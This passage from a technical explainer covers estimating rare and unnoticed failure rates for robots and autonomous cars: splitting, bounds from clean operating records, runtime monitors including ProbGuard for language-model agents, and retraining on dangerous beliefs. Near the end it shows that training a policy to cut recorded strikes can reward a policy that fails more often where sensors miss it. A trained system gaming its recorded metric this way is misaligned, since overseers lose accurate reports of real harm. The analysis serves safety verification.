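| Inverted pendulum | 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 81% | 53% | 6% |
| Car approaching a crosswalk | 5.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 28% | 22% | 9% |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 2.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 54% | 26% | 18% |
| F-16 ground collision avoidance | 6.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 74% | 113% | 9% |

Plain simulation did badly because 50,000 runs contain only one to three failures on average. The pendulum can fall to either side, but the cross-entropy method learned to push it only one way, and its estimates were 54% too low on average. The reference values are uncertain by 4% to 7% because each is based on about 200 to 660 failures. The smallest errors in the last column are therefore close to the limit of what this comparison can measure.

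In the paper's formulation, the system acts on its latest observation. A policy that acts on beliefs can behave differently in the same true state. For example, a robot in the state near may go or wait, depending on earlier readings. The weights would still be correct for such a policy, but the networks would also need the belief as an input to choose disturbances well.

The verifier still does not know how far a single estimate may be from the truth. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) presents an estimator whose error, after a finite number of samples, stays within a stated limit with a stated confidence.

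### Splitting

Splitting leaves the probabilities alone and spends the computing time on runs that are already close to failure. Engineers first define a series of levels, each closer to failure than the last. The verifier then takes these steps:

1. Start a fixed number of runs, and continue each until it reaches the first level or time runs out.
2. Record the share that reached the level, and discard the others.
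3. Copy the successful runs until the original number is restored.
4. Continue the copies to the next level with fresh random events, and repeat until the last level, which is the failure itself.
5. Multiply the shares.

Suppose the robot's levels are "near" and "struck", and 1,000 runs start in "clear" with two moves each. About 190 reach "near", 100 of them on the first move and 90 on the second. Copying these 190 runs brings the total back to 1,000, of which about 526 have a move left. A fifth of those 526, or about 105, end in a strike. The estimated probability of a strike is therefore 0.19 × 0.105, or about 2%.

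Each copy needs the full state of the simulator, including the time left, and also the belief if the policy acts on beliefs. The levels can depend on true distances that the system cannot sense, so splitting also works for hidden failures.

In *Rare Collision Risk Estimation of Autonomous Vehicles with Multi-Agent Situation Awareness*, Zaker, Blom and colleagues (2024) used splitting to estimate the risk when two autonomous cars move into the same gap from opposite sides. One car becomes aware of the other when zones around them overlap. After a short delay, it estimates the time to collision and may turn back. Six nested ellipses around each car define the levels. The smallest ellipse just encloses the car, and the largest is twice that size. A run reaches a level when the two cars' ellipses of that size meet. They averaged 100 trials with 100 runs at each level. In *ARCH-COMP25 Category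 Report*, Abate, Akbarzadeh and colleagues (2025) present the scenario and its results as a benchmark for verification tools.

| Relative size of the awareness zone | Splitting | Plain simulation |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5825 | 1.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.8 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 1.6275 | 8.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 7.9 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 1.6725 | 7.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 0 |
| 1.7 | 2.9 × 10⁻⁶ | 0 |
| 1.7375 | 5.4 × 10⁻⁷ | 0 |

Splitting and plain simulation roughly agree for the smaller zones. For the largest zone, splitting gave a probability of about one in two million, while plain simulation produced no collisions. Plain simulation would need about 184 million runs to estimate this probability with a 10% standard error, whereas splitting used at most 60,000 partial runs.

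The zeros don't confirm the small values, however, and one of them may be evidence against the method. Neither paper gives the number of plain runs separately, but 7.9 × 10⁻⁵ would fit 79 collisions in a million runs. If plain simulation used a million runs for every zone size and the true probability were 7.6 × 10⁻⁶, the chance of finding no collisions would be about one in 2,000, so splitting may have overestimated the risk there. At 5.4 × 10⁻⁷, finding none would not be surprising. The papers also report only the mean of the 100 trials, not their spread.

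According to *A Taxonomy of Distance Metrics for Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (2026), the efficiency of splitting depends strongly on where engineers place the levels. Distance is a natural way to define the levels for a collision, but it would not help with a case like the Cruise dragging, where the car was already touching the pedestrian. The levels would have to describe something else, such as how much of the tracking had failed.

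Some companies already use splitting, which engineers also call subset simulation. Practitioners interviewed for *From Research to Practice* (2026), a review of how industry tests autonomous driving, said they used similar techniques but found them hard to apply to scenarios with many variables.

### Records without failures

Operating data can test assumptions that a simulator shares with the backward search. Suppose a fleet completes n independent runs, each with the same failure probability p, and every failure would be recorded. The chance of a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

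(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from −ln 0.05 = 2.996. After 3,000 clean runs, the bound is 0.1%.

If only a share d of failures is recorded, a run produces a recorded failure with probability pd. Replacing p with pd in the equation gives

p ≈ 3/(nd)

With 3,000 clean runs, the bound rises to 0.2% if the fraction of failures recorded, d, is one half, and to 2% if d is 0.05. At a failure probability of 2%, the robot would have about 60 strikes in 3,000 two-step runs, and with d at 0.05 the record would still be clean about one time in 20. If d is unknown, there is no bound, because a value of d close to zero makes a clean record likely whatever the failure probability.

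Here d covers every step from the event to the verifier's data. If the verifier works from the operator's reports, a failure that a sensor registers but the operator leaves out counts as unrecorded.

Epidemiologists have the same problem when a survey with an imperfect test finds no cases. *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection* explains that proving with certainty that a population is free of infection would require testing every individual with a perfect test. *REal-time Assessment of Community Transmission (REACT) of SARS-CoV-2 virus*, the protocol of a coronavirus study in England, assumes that its test detects 65% of infections and never gives a false positive. If all 317 tests in an area are negative, the protocol rules out a prevalence above 1.7%, and with 476 negative tests, above 1.2%. The formula gives slightly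 lower bounds of 1.5% and 1.0%.

*Substantiating freedom from parasitic infection* gives a formula for the chance of a positive result when false alarms are possible. In this section's notation, it is pd + (1 − p)a, where a is the chance of a false alarm in a run without a failure. *Verifying Elimination Programs with a Special Emphasis on Cysticercosis Endpoints* uses the same formula to estimate the prevalence from the number of positives.

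The robot's verifier could count every beep-quiet history as an alarm. This history occurs in 72% of runs with a strike and 11.8% of harmless runs, so 3,000 runs produce about 390 alarms, only 43 of them from strikes. Solving for p, the share of runs with a strike, gives 2%, but the 95% interval runs from about 0% to 4%. An error of one percentage point in the false-alarm rate would shift the estimate by about 1.6 percentage points.

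The formulas also assume independent runs. Runs by the same robot in the same storeroom tend to resemble each other, so they provide less information than the same number of independent runs. Stevenson multiplies the sample size needed for independent data by a design effect of 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of observations in each group and ρ is the correlation within groups. If 30 robots complete 100 runs each and ρ is 0.05, the design effect is about 6. The 3,000 runs then provide only as much information as about 500 independent ones, and the bound for perfect detection rises from 0.1% to roughly 0.6%. A software update can also change p, so earlier runs may be weak evidence about the new version.

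### Measuring the chance of detection

Engineers can estimate d, the probability that a failure is recorded, by staging failures and counting how many reach the record. If 10 of 20 staged strikes are recorded, the estimate is 0.5, but d could plausibly be as low as 0.27. After 3,000 runs with no recorded failures, taking d as 0.5 gives a 95% upper bound of 0.2% on the failure rate per run. Using 0.27 and allowing for uncertainty in both d and the failure rate raises that bound to 0.45%. If none of the 20 strikes is recorded, d could be zero, so there is no bound.

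The staged strikes need the same mix of objects hit as real ones. Suppose half of real strikes hit boxes and are recorded 90% of the time, while the other half hit shelf legs and are recorded 10% of the time. The overall d is 0.5, but engineers who stage only box strikes will measure 0.9. If they don't know the mix, they can use the lowest d for any kind of strike, here 0.1, which raises the bound to 1%.

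Audits measure detection on real runs. Suppose a fleet completes 4,000 runs with 20 recorded strikes. Inspectors thoroughly examine 398 of the other 3,980 runs, chosen at random, and find six unrecorded strikes. That suggests about 60 unrecorded strikes among the 3,980, so d, the fraction of strikes recorded, is 20/80 = 0.25 and the failure probability is 2%. With only six unrecorded strikes found, d could lie anywhere from about 0.13 to 0.48.

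An audit can also bound the failure probability without using d. If inspectors examine 300 randomly chosen runs closely enough to catch any failure, and find none, the failure probability is at most 1% with 95% confidence.

A second, independent sensor offers another way to estimate d. Suppose a contact switch and a microphone each register 20 strikes, with ten in common. The switch registered half of the strikes the microphone did, which suggests that d is 0.5 for the switch and that there were 40 strikes in total. This works only if one sensor is no more likely to miss a strike when the other misses it. If there were another 40 soft strikes that neither could register, the true d for the switch would be 0.25.

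The same assumption, that errors are independent, matters for the car itself. Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, describe the methods behind a BMW system that drives in motorway traffic jams while the driver looks away from the road. In an illustrative example, a camera, a lidar and a radar miss a pedestrian 0, 1 and 2 times in 1,000 encounters, and the car brakes if at least two of them detect the pedestrian. If the errors are independent, the chance that the car fails to brake is about 1.1 in 100,000. Reaching the same estimate by testing the combined system directly would take about 100,000 encounters without a failure. But if a common cause, such as heavy spray, made two sensors fail together once in 10,000 encounters, the real probability would be about ten times higher, and there would be only about a 10% chance of seeing such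 a case in 1,000 encounters.

### Bayesian estimates

Werling and colleagues estimate each sensor's miss probability as (k + 1)/(n + 2), where k is the number of misses in n encounters. This is the Bayesian average if every probability from 0 to 1 was equally likely before the test. After 3,000 runs with perfect detection and no observed failures, the same formula gives a failure probability of 0.03%.

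The result depends on the prior, which is what the verifier assumed before the runs. If the verifier also treats every value of d from 0 to 1 as equally likely, the 95% upper bound after 3,000 clean runs is about 65%. Some priors on d would give a much lower bound, but the reduction would come from the assumption about detection rather than from the runs.

*On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) discusses conservative Bayesian inference, which needs only part of a prior. The verifier states what other evidence supports, and the method uses the least favourable prior consistent with that statement. Suppose the verifier is 90% confident, from the design and earlier tests, that the failure probability is at most one in 10,000. After 3,000 clean runs with perfect detection, their confidence that it is at most one in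 1,000 is at least 99.3%. If the probability of detecting a failure, d, is only 0.05, the guaranteed confidence falls to 91%, so the runs have added almost nothing. The initial 90% still has to be justified by evidence other than these runs.

### Near misses

Near misses are more frequent than failures and, for some systems, easier to detect. The robot's sensor beeps with probability 0.8 when an object is near, and with probability 0.1 when the robot is in clear or after a strike. In 3,000 runs, about 510 first readings (17%) will be beeps, so the estimated share of robots in near is (0.17 − 0.1)/(0.8 − 0.1) = 10%, with a standard error of one percentage point. Multiplying by the 0.2 chance of a strike from near gives a two-step risk of 2%, with a standard error of 0.2 points. The estimate from beep-quiet alarms had a standard error five times as large.

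This calculation assumes that every failure passes through a near miss and that engineers know how often a near miss becomes a failure. If the chance of a near miss becoming a strike were actually 0.4, the first readings would look the same, but the estimate would be half the true risk. Engineers therefore have to measure that chance separately in staged tests.

Engineers can also test a simulator by comparing its near-miss rate with the rate on the road. In an example by Zhao and colleagues, a car has 17 near misses in 500 road scenarios (3.4%) and 45 in 2,000 comparable simulated ones (2.25%). They require 95% confidence that the two estimates differ by less than two percentage points, but the data support only 83% confidence. Doubling the number of simulated runs raises the confidence to 91%. After engineers improve the simulator, it produces 58 near misses in 2,000 scenarios (2.9%) and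 just meets the 95% requirement.

Two percentage points is a wide tolerance for a rate of 3.4%. Zhao and colleagues also warn that when failures are rare, a small road sample will usually contain none, so a simulator that wrongly produces none may still pass. Matching the near-miss rate can't rule this out, because a simulator may reproduce how often cars come close and still misrepresent what happens on contact.

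### What each disagreement points to

Zhao and colleagues split the gap between a simulated and a road estimate into the sampling error of each and the simulator's own bias. More runs reduce only the sampling errors. The verifier should therefore check whether chance could explain a disagreement before looking for one of these faults:

| Disagreement | Likely fault | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| The backward lower bound is above the rate in forward runs from the same tables | Double counting, unchecked actions, wrong beliefs or a different horizon | Compare the contribution of each history |
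| The backward lower bound is well below that rate | The search has missed histories | Replay the simulated failures and add the missing candidates |
| The backward upper bound is below that rate | The calculation has left out or undercounted some probability | Check that the explored and unexplored histories add up to 100% |
| Importance sampling or splitting gives less than plain simulation | The proposal or the levels miss a kind of failure | Sort the plain failures by kind |
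| The detailed simulator fails more or less often than the tables predict | States are too coarse, errors persist or the tables rest on too little data | Test whether earlier states or errors help predict the next step |
| Total rates agree, but failures follow different histories | The observation model is wrong | Measure the readings after failures again |
| Corrected records show more failures than the simulator | The simulator lacks a failure, real conditions are harsher, false alarms count as failures, or d is set too low | Inspect the recorded failures and reproduce them in the simulator |
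| Corrected records show fewer failures, but near misses agree | d is set too high, or near misses lead to failure less often than assumed | Stage near misses and failures |
| Corrected records show fewer failures and fewer near misses | Real conditions are milder, or the system records too little of both | Compare routes, weather and traffic, then audit a random sample |

The figures can all agree and still share an error. If the definition of failure leaves out crashes between other vehicles, the backward search, the simulator and the records will all miss them.

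Suppose the backward search and the simulator both put the robot's two-step risk at 2%, but 3,000 operating runs contain only three recorded strikes. At that risk, the engineers expected about 60 strikes, and they believe the contact switch fires in a quarter of strikes, so they expected about 15 to be recorded. The chance of recording three or fewer would be about one in 5,000. The first reading is a beep in 17% of runs, as predicted, which suggests that the robot comes near objects as often as the model assumes. Either fewer of these encounters end in a strike than the model assumes, or the switch fires in fewer strikes. To find out which, the engineers can place the robot near an object, let it move 200 times, and count the strikes with a camera. If the table is right, they will see about 40 strikes. The switch will fire in about ten of those if d, the probability that it fires in a strike,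 is 0.25, and in about two if d is 0.05.

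## Using the result for warnings and for retraining the policy

The failure probability is an average over all possible runs, but a warning has to depend on the readings in the current run. The robot's two-step risk is 2% on average, but after a first beep its next move alone has a 9.4% chance of hitting something. Yildiz and colleagues propose that a car could warn its driver to take over when it reaches a dangerous belief in their backward tree, and that engineers could retrain the policy on those beliefs.

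### Finding the nearest stored belief

A tree contains a limited number of beliefs, and a system in operation will almost never hold exactly one of them. Yildiz and colleagues therefore look up the nearest one, using the straight-line distance between two beliefs b and c:

√( Σₛ (b(s) − c(s))² )

The risk figure comes from the history of the stored belief, on the assumption that the system would get from its present belief to the failure by the same actions and readings as from the stored one. The lookup is fast enough for a moving car. With 5,261 stored beliefs over at most 1,296 states, as in the intersection study, it takes about seven million multiplications, which a computer can do well within the tenth of a second between two decisions.

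To test this in the gridworld, the researchers drew 1,000 random beliefs at each of several distances from every stored belief and measured the error in the estimated probabilities. The average relative error grew with distance, because the stored history fits a distant belief less well. It also grew with the number of steps back, because each belief update adds some error. The absolute error also grew with distance, but was largest two steps from the target cell. Further back, the true and estimated probabilities were both close to zero, so they could not differ by much.

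The target in this test was again the agent's goal rather than a failure. The paper does not report the rates of missed or false warnings for the gridworld or the intersection.

### Why the bound may not carry over

Yildiz and colleagues conclude that combining the lookup with their lower-bound theorem gives a lower bound for any belief. But the theorem covers only the belief the history starts from, and the policy may choose a different action at a nearby belief.

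Suppose the robot's tree stores the belief after one beep, 0.53 clear and 0.47 near. From there, the history "go, quiet" gives a lower bound of 8.5% on the chance of a strike. A robot that started in a more crowded aisle might hold a belief of 0.49 clear and 0.51 near. The distance between the two beliefs is only 0.06, out of a possible 1.41. But with the second belief the robot waits, so the monitor would report a risk of at least 8.5% on a step where the robot cannot hit anything.

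The verifier can fix this by taking only the history from the tree and recomputing its bound from the system's current belief, checking the actions as in the backward search. In the example, the check fails immediately and the bound correctly drops to zero.

The recomputed figure is only a lower bound, so it can justify a warning, but silence requires an upper bound. For the robot, the recursion with the most dangerous action gives one with a single weighted sum. After one beep, the risk over the next two moves is at most 0.53 × 0.02 + 0.47 × 0.26 = 13.3%. For a car, such a bound is usually too high to be useful.

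Every belief has a nearest stored belief, even when that stored belief is far away and the system is in no danger. A monitor that uses stored probabilities directly should therefore have a maximum distance beyond which it reports no probability.

### Warning of a past or a future failure

If failures are hidden, a warning can mean that the system has probably failed already or that it is about to. The table gives both probabilities for the robot.

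| Readings so far | Robot has already hit something | Next move hits something |
|---|---|---|
| beep | 0% | 9.4% |
| beep, quiet | 11.1% | 1.0% |
| quiet, quiet | 0.5% | 0.5% |

After the first beep, stopping the robot can still prevent a strike. A warning then would come in 17% of runs and precede 80% of the strikes that happen within two steps. After a beep and then silence, stopping has little effect on the risk, so someone should inspect the robot and the shelf instead. They would inspect 13% of all runs, find 72% of the strikes, and find nothing in eight out of nine inspections.

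A single combined probability would hide this difference. The proposed warning for the car covers only future collisions, since the car is supposed to notice past ones. The tree for the intersection reaches back two seconds, so the driver would have at most that long to react.

### Monitors that assume failures are noticed

Other researchers have built runtime monitors without a backward tree over beliefs. Feng, An and Xu (2025), in *Runtime Safety and Reach-avoid Prediction of Stochastic Systems via Observation-aware Barrier Functions*, bound the probability that a system will stay safe, given what it has observed so far. Each observation tells the monitor that the true state lies in a certain set. They use one function of time and state to find a number p, which the joint probability of these observations and a failure cannot exceed. With a second function they find a number q, which the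 probability of the observations cannot be below. By the definition of conditional probability,

P(safe | observations) ≥ 1 − p/q

For the robot's next move after one beep, the exact values are p = 0.016 and q = 0.17, so the probability of staying safe is 90.6%. With looser bounds of 0.02 for p and 0.15 for q, the guarantee falls to 86.7%. It is harder to get a useful guarantee from a long sequence of observations, because each sequence is improbable. If a sequence has a probability of one in a million, overestimating p by one in a million makes the bound useless.

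Most of the computation happens before the system goes into service, and the monitor updates the bounds as observations arrive. The guarantee covers everything the system will do from then on. But Feng and colleagues assume that the system has not entered the unsafe set so far, because entering it is "typically a detectable event". They also require every observation to rule out the unsafe set. A quiet reading from the robot's sensor does not rule it out, since the sensor is usually quiet after a strike.

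Assuming that the robot has not already hit something can make a large difference to the estimated risk. After a beep and then silence, a monitor that makes this assumption calculates a 1.1% chance that the robot will have hit something by the end of its next move. The correct figure is 12.1%. The guarantee therefore does not hold for hidden failures.

*ProbGuard* (Wang and Wei, 2025) monitors agents controlled by language models. It represents the state at each moment as a set of answers to yes-or-no questions, such as whether the stove is on and whether the household robot is in the kitchen. It builds a Markov chain by counting how often one state follows another in recorded runs, then computes the probability that the agent will stay safe from its current state. If this probability falls below a threshold, the monitor can stop the agent or add a warning to the language model's prompt.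 In one example, the agent is about to leave the kitchen with the stove on, and the predicted probability of staying safe is 86%, below the threshold of 90%.

With enough recorded runs, the computed probability is within a chosen error of the true probability, at a chosen confidence level. The number of runs needed grows with the square of a factor that measures how much small errors in the transition probabilities can change the result. In driving, this factor is between 10⁷ and 10⁸, so Wang and Wei did not try to record that many runs. They used 30 runs per scenario to see whether the warnings would still be useful.

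The warning came before the collision or traffic violation in all seven scenarios tested on Apollo, a driving system that does not use a language model. It came between 0.01 and 15.84 seconds ahead with a threshold of 30%, and between 0.77 and 38.66 seconds ahead with 70%. In household tasks, adding warnings to the prompt reduced unsafe behaviour by 65% and kept 80% of the original task completion. Stopping the agent reduced unsafe behaviour by 94%, but the agent completed fewer tasks.

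The monitor treats the answers to its questions as correct. If the robot's camera fails to detect that the stove is on, the monitor starts from the wrong state, and no amount of training data corrects this. Such a monitor in the Cruise car would have received the same wrong label for the impact as the rest of the software. To cover hidden failures, engineers would have to treat the answers as readings with known error rates, which turns the Markov chain into a hidden Markov model.

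### Monitors that allow for unnoticed failures

*Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (Skurka, Junges and colleagues, 2026) starts from such a model and gives each transition probability a range. For any sequence of readings, the monitor reports the highest risk that the ranges allow. If the true model lies within the ranges, the reported risk is never below the exact risk computed from the same readings with the true model.

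This guarantee also holds for hidden failures, because the method defines failure by the system's true state. In the paper's worked example, an unsafe state and a safe one produce the same reading, and the monitor accounts for both. For the robot, the test data put the belief in failure after two beeps between about 0.5% and 12%, so a cautious monitor would report 12%.

The training runs must record the true state, so the engineers still have to simulate or label the failures. The method starts with very wide probability ranges and narrows them as data comes in. Skurka and colleagues prove that the ranges converge to the true probabilities as the number of runs grows without limit, if the model has the right states. They do not prove that the ranges contain the true probabilities after any particular number of runs.

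Tests compared the cautious monitor with one that used a single estimate for each probability. In a simulation of two robots, the single-estimate monitor underestimated the risk of almost half of the reading sequences, while the cautious monitor almost never did. The difference was largest in a test with states that the system rarely visits. The single-estimate monitor rated some very dangerous sequences as low-risk there because it had learned the probabilities from very few cases. Data on the states that follow a hidden failure is likely to be sparse too.

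The cautious monitor can also fail. It underestimated the risk for some sequences in a model of the game snakes and ladders that left out some of the state variables. On the largest models, every monitor's estimates were far from ideal. In a model with 2,161 states, the cautious monitor took 20 milliseconds per risk estimate, compared with 1.8 milliseconds for the single-estimate monitor.

A monitor may also be able to choose which readings it gets. *Information-Driven Active Perception for k-step Predictive Safety Monitoring* (Udupa and Fu, 2026) trains a neural network to choose one sensor, or none, at each step, so that the monitor is as certain as possible whether a failure will happen within the next k steps. The paper measures uncertainty by entropy, which is highest when the probability of failure is 50% and zero when the monitor is certain. Using a sensor carries a penalty, which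 is larger when the monitor switches to a different one.

The simulated robot carries a chemical through a building with 45 locations and two moving obstacles. The monitor has ten sensors, each covering a few locations and missing what is there 15% of the time. The table gives the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability of failure and the outcome (1 for a failure, 0 for none). Lower scores are better.

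| Steps ahead | Random choice of sensor | Trained choice | True state known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.179 | 0.056 | 0.015 |
| 5 | 0.193 | 0.094 | 0.058 |
| 15 | 0.201 | 0.140 | 0.112 |

The calculation covers hidden failures because its states record whether a failure has occurred, as the failure flag does, while the readings depend only on the physical situation. The robot's verifier could use the same idea to decide when to switch on a microphone that detects impacts. However, Udupa and Fu assume that the transition and observation models are known, and they give no bound on the risk. Better readings make the prediction more accurate under the model but do not reveal errors in the model itself.

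Vahs, Verhagen and Tumova (2026), in *Safety-critical Control Under Partial Observability*, correct the robot's actions rather than only issuing warnings. They aim to keep the probability that the true state enters an unsafe region during a set period below a chosen limit, whether or not the robot would detect this. They represent the belief with particles, sample states that they move and reweight as readings arrive, and use conformal prediction to turn these samples into a guarantee.

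The guarantee assumes that the particles are independent samples from the correct belief, which becomes true only as their number grows without limit. Conformal prediction also needs at least (1 − δ)/δ samples to keep the probability of an error below δ, so a limit of one in a million takes about a million particles. Rare hidden failures are hard to represent with particles. After two quiet readings, the robot would have hit something in only about five of 1,000 particles. If the probability of a collision were one in 100,000, usually none of the 1,000 would include one.

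### Retraining on the dangerous beliefs

Yildiz and colleagues retrain the policy with point-based value iteration. Like Lesser and Oishi's method, this keeps one alpha-vector for each belief in a chosen set, but here the entries are expected rewards. Yildiz and colleagues add the beliefs from the backward tree to the set and recompute the vectors, so the new policy contains plans suited to those beliefs. The old policy was trained without them and may have chosen poor actions there.

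The rewards stay the same. At the intersection, completing the turn adds 100 points, a collision subtracts 1,000, and every tenth of a second of delay subtracts 20. The delay penalty stops the car from sitting still to avoid collisions, but it also leads a policy that maximises reward to accept an increase of roughly two percentage points in the chance of a collision to finish a tenth of a second sooner.

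The table gives the median collision probability over the beliefs in the tree at four times before a collision.

| Time before collision | Initial policy | Retrained policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 60.26% | 35.03% |
| 0.5 s | 20.39% | 1.41% |
| 1.0 s | 12.62% | 0.02% |
| 2.0 s | 5.03% | 0.000008% |

The reduction is much larger at longer times, when the car can still brake. At a tenth of a second, even the retrained policy usually has too little time to change the outcome.

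Some of the printed figures are wrong. For the initial policy, the maximum is below the median at six of the 20 times. At 0.7 seconds, for example, the paper gives a median of 16.73% and a maximum of 15.91%. The figures for half a second do not have this problem, but they come from the same table, and it is unclear which columns contain the errors.

The probabilities for the retrained policy may also be only lower bounds on the true collision probabilities. A median of 0.000008% is about one collision in 12 million runs. Measuring it to within 10% by simulation would take over a billion runs for each belief, but the gridworld tests used 100,000. The researchers therefore probably calculated these values instead of simulating them, and the only calculation the paper describes is the path probability of a recorded history, which gives only a lower bound.

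The gridworld results are open to a similar question. The tree for the unsafe cell has 3,187 beliefs, and retraining reduced the median probability of entering the cell on the next step from 20.81% to 0.12%. From five steps back, every printed probability was zero. An agent next to the unsafe cell enters it with a probability between 10% and 70%, depending on the direction it chooses. No policy can therefore reduce the one-step probability from a given belief to less than a seventh of its old value, so the median cannot fall below about 3%. The reported 0.12% cannot be the median one-step risk from the same beliefs under the stated model.

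The paper also describes the unsafe cell inconsistently. The setup and the appendix place it at (2, 5) with a penalty of 25, while the retraining experiment places it at (2, 3) with a penalty of 10. The list of rewards includes no such cell.

The researchers report no new tree for the retrained policy, and in both experiments the number of beliefs at each depth is the same before and after retraining. This suggests that they evaluated the new policy at the beliefs they had found for the old one. For the gridworld, they also sampled random beliefs around the stored ones and found a median improvement of 4.69%, which depended little on distance from the stored beliefs. Because these samples were centred on the old tree, the test could miss new dangers elsewhere.

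### A lower bound can fall while the risk rises

Yildiz and colleagues argue that retraining does not require upper bounds. They write that by reducing the lower bound, "we guarantee that the true risk does not increase". This does not follow, because a lower bound of zero is compatible with any risk.

Suppose the search has found only the robot's beep-quiet history, which gives a lower bound of 1.44% on the two-step risk. If engineers retrain the policy to avoid this history, the policy might change in one of two ways.

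The robot may learn to stop when its belief that an object is near exceeds 0.4 instead of 0.5. After a first beep the belief is 0.47, so the robot now waits. A strike requires that an object is near, the first reading is quiet, and the next move hits the object. The probability of all three is 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.4%.

The robot may instead learn to swerve after a beep. Suppose it hits something 30% of the time when it swerves in the crowded storeroom, whether or not an object was behind it. A beep comes in 17% of runs, so swerving causes a strike in 0.17 × 0.3 = 5.1% of all runs. Strikes after a quiet first reading add 0.4 percentage points, for a total of 5.5%.

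| After a first beep, the robot | Lower bound from the recorded history | True two-step risk |
|---|---|---|
| goes (original policy) | 1.44% | 2.0% |
| waits | 0 | 0.4% |
| swerves | 0 | 5.5% |

In the recorded history, the robot goes after hearing the beep. Neither new policy does this, so the history has probability zero under both and the bound falls to zero, even though one policy is five times safer than the original and the other is almost three times as dangerous. Retraining has removed a known path to failure, and finding out what has replaced it requires a new calculation.

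Retraining on a complete model would normally avoid this mistake, because a planner that accounts for the 30% figure would rule out swerving as too risky. The mistake becomes likely if the model omits that risk. The old policy never swerved, so its records contain no data on swerving, and the engineers may have assumed that swerving was safe.

### The check after retraining

A fall in the lower bound is good evidence that retraining reduced the risk only if the search found nearly all of the risk both before and after retraining. Otherwise, the verifier has to compare an upper bound on the new policy's total risk with the lower bound on the old policy's risk. If the upper bound is smaller, retraining has made the system safer under the model. The waiting robot passes this test because its exact risk of 0.4% is below the old policy's lower bound of 1.44%.

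In general, the verifier has to repeat the analysis for the new policy:

1. Measure the transition and observation probabilities for any action that the new policy takes in new situations.
2. Find the candidate final beliefs again, because the new policy leads to different histories.
3. Search backward from these candidates under the new policy.
4. Estimate the total failure probability from the original starting belief, with new forward simulations that count true failures.

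The simulations in the last step would expose the swerving robot quickly, as long as the simulator represents the danger of swerving. In 1,000 two-step runs, the swerving robot would hit something about 55 times, compared with about 20 for the original policy.

Counting recorded failures could lead to the opposite conclusion. Suppose the contact switch is on the rear bumper and registers a quarter of the strikes there, but none on the robot's side. With the original policy, it would record a strike in 0.5% of runs. With the retrained policy, if all the strikes from swerving are on the side, it would register only a quarter of the other strikes, which occur in 0.4% of runs, so the recorded rate would be 0.1%. The recorded rate would fall to a fifth of its original value while the true rate almost tripled. Training a policy to reduce recorded strikes would reward this change.

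The two robots must also be compared over the same amount of work. The waiting robot's risk is only 0.4% partly because it makes fewer moves in two steps. If it can wait as long as it needs to make two moves, its risk is about 0.8%, because it sometimes starts moving again after a misleading quiet reading. This is still safer than the original robot, but in about 6% of runs the waiting robot never makes the second move because the object behind it keeps setting off the sensor, and someone has to come and move the object.
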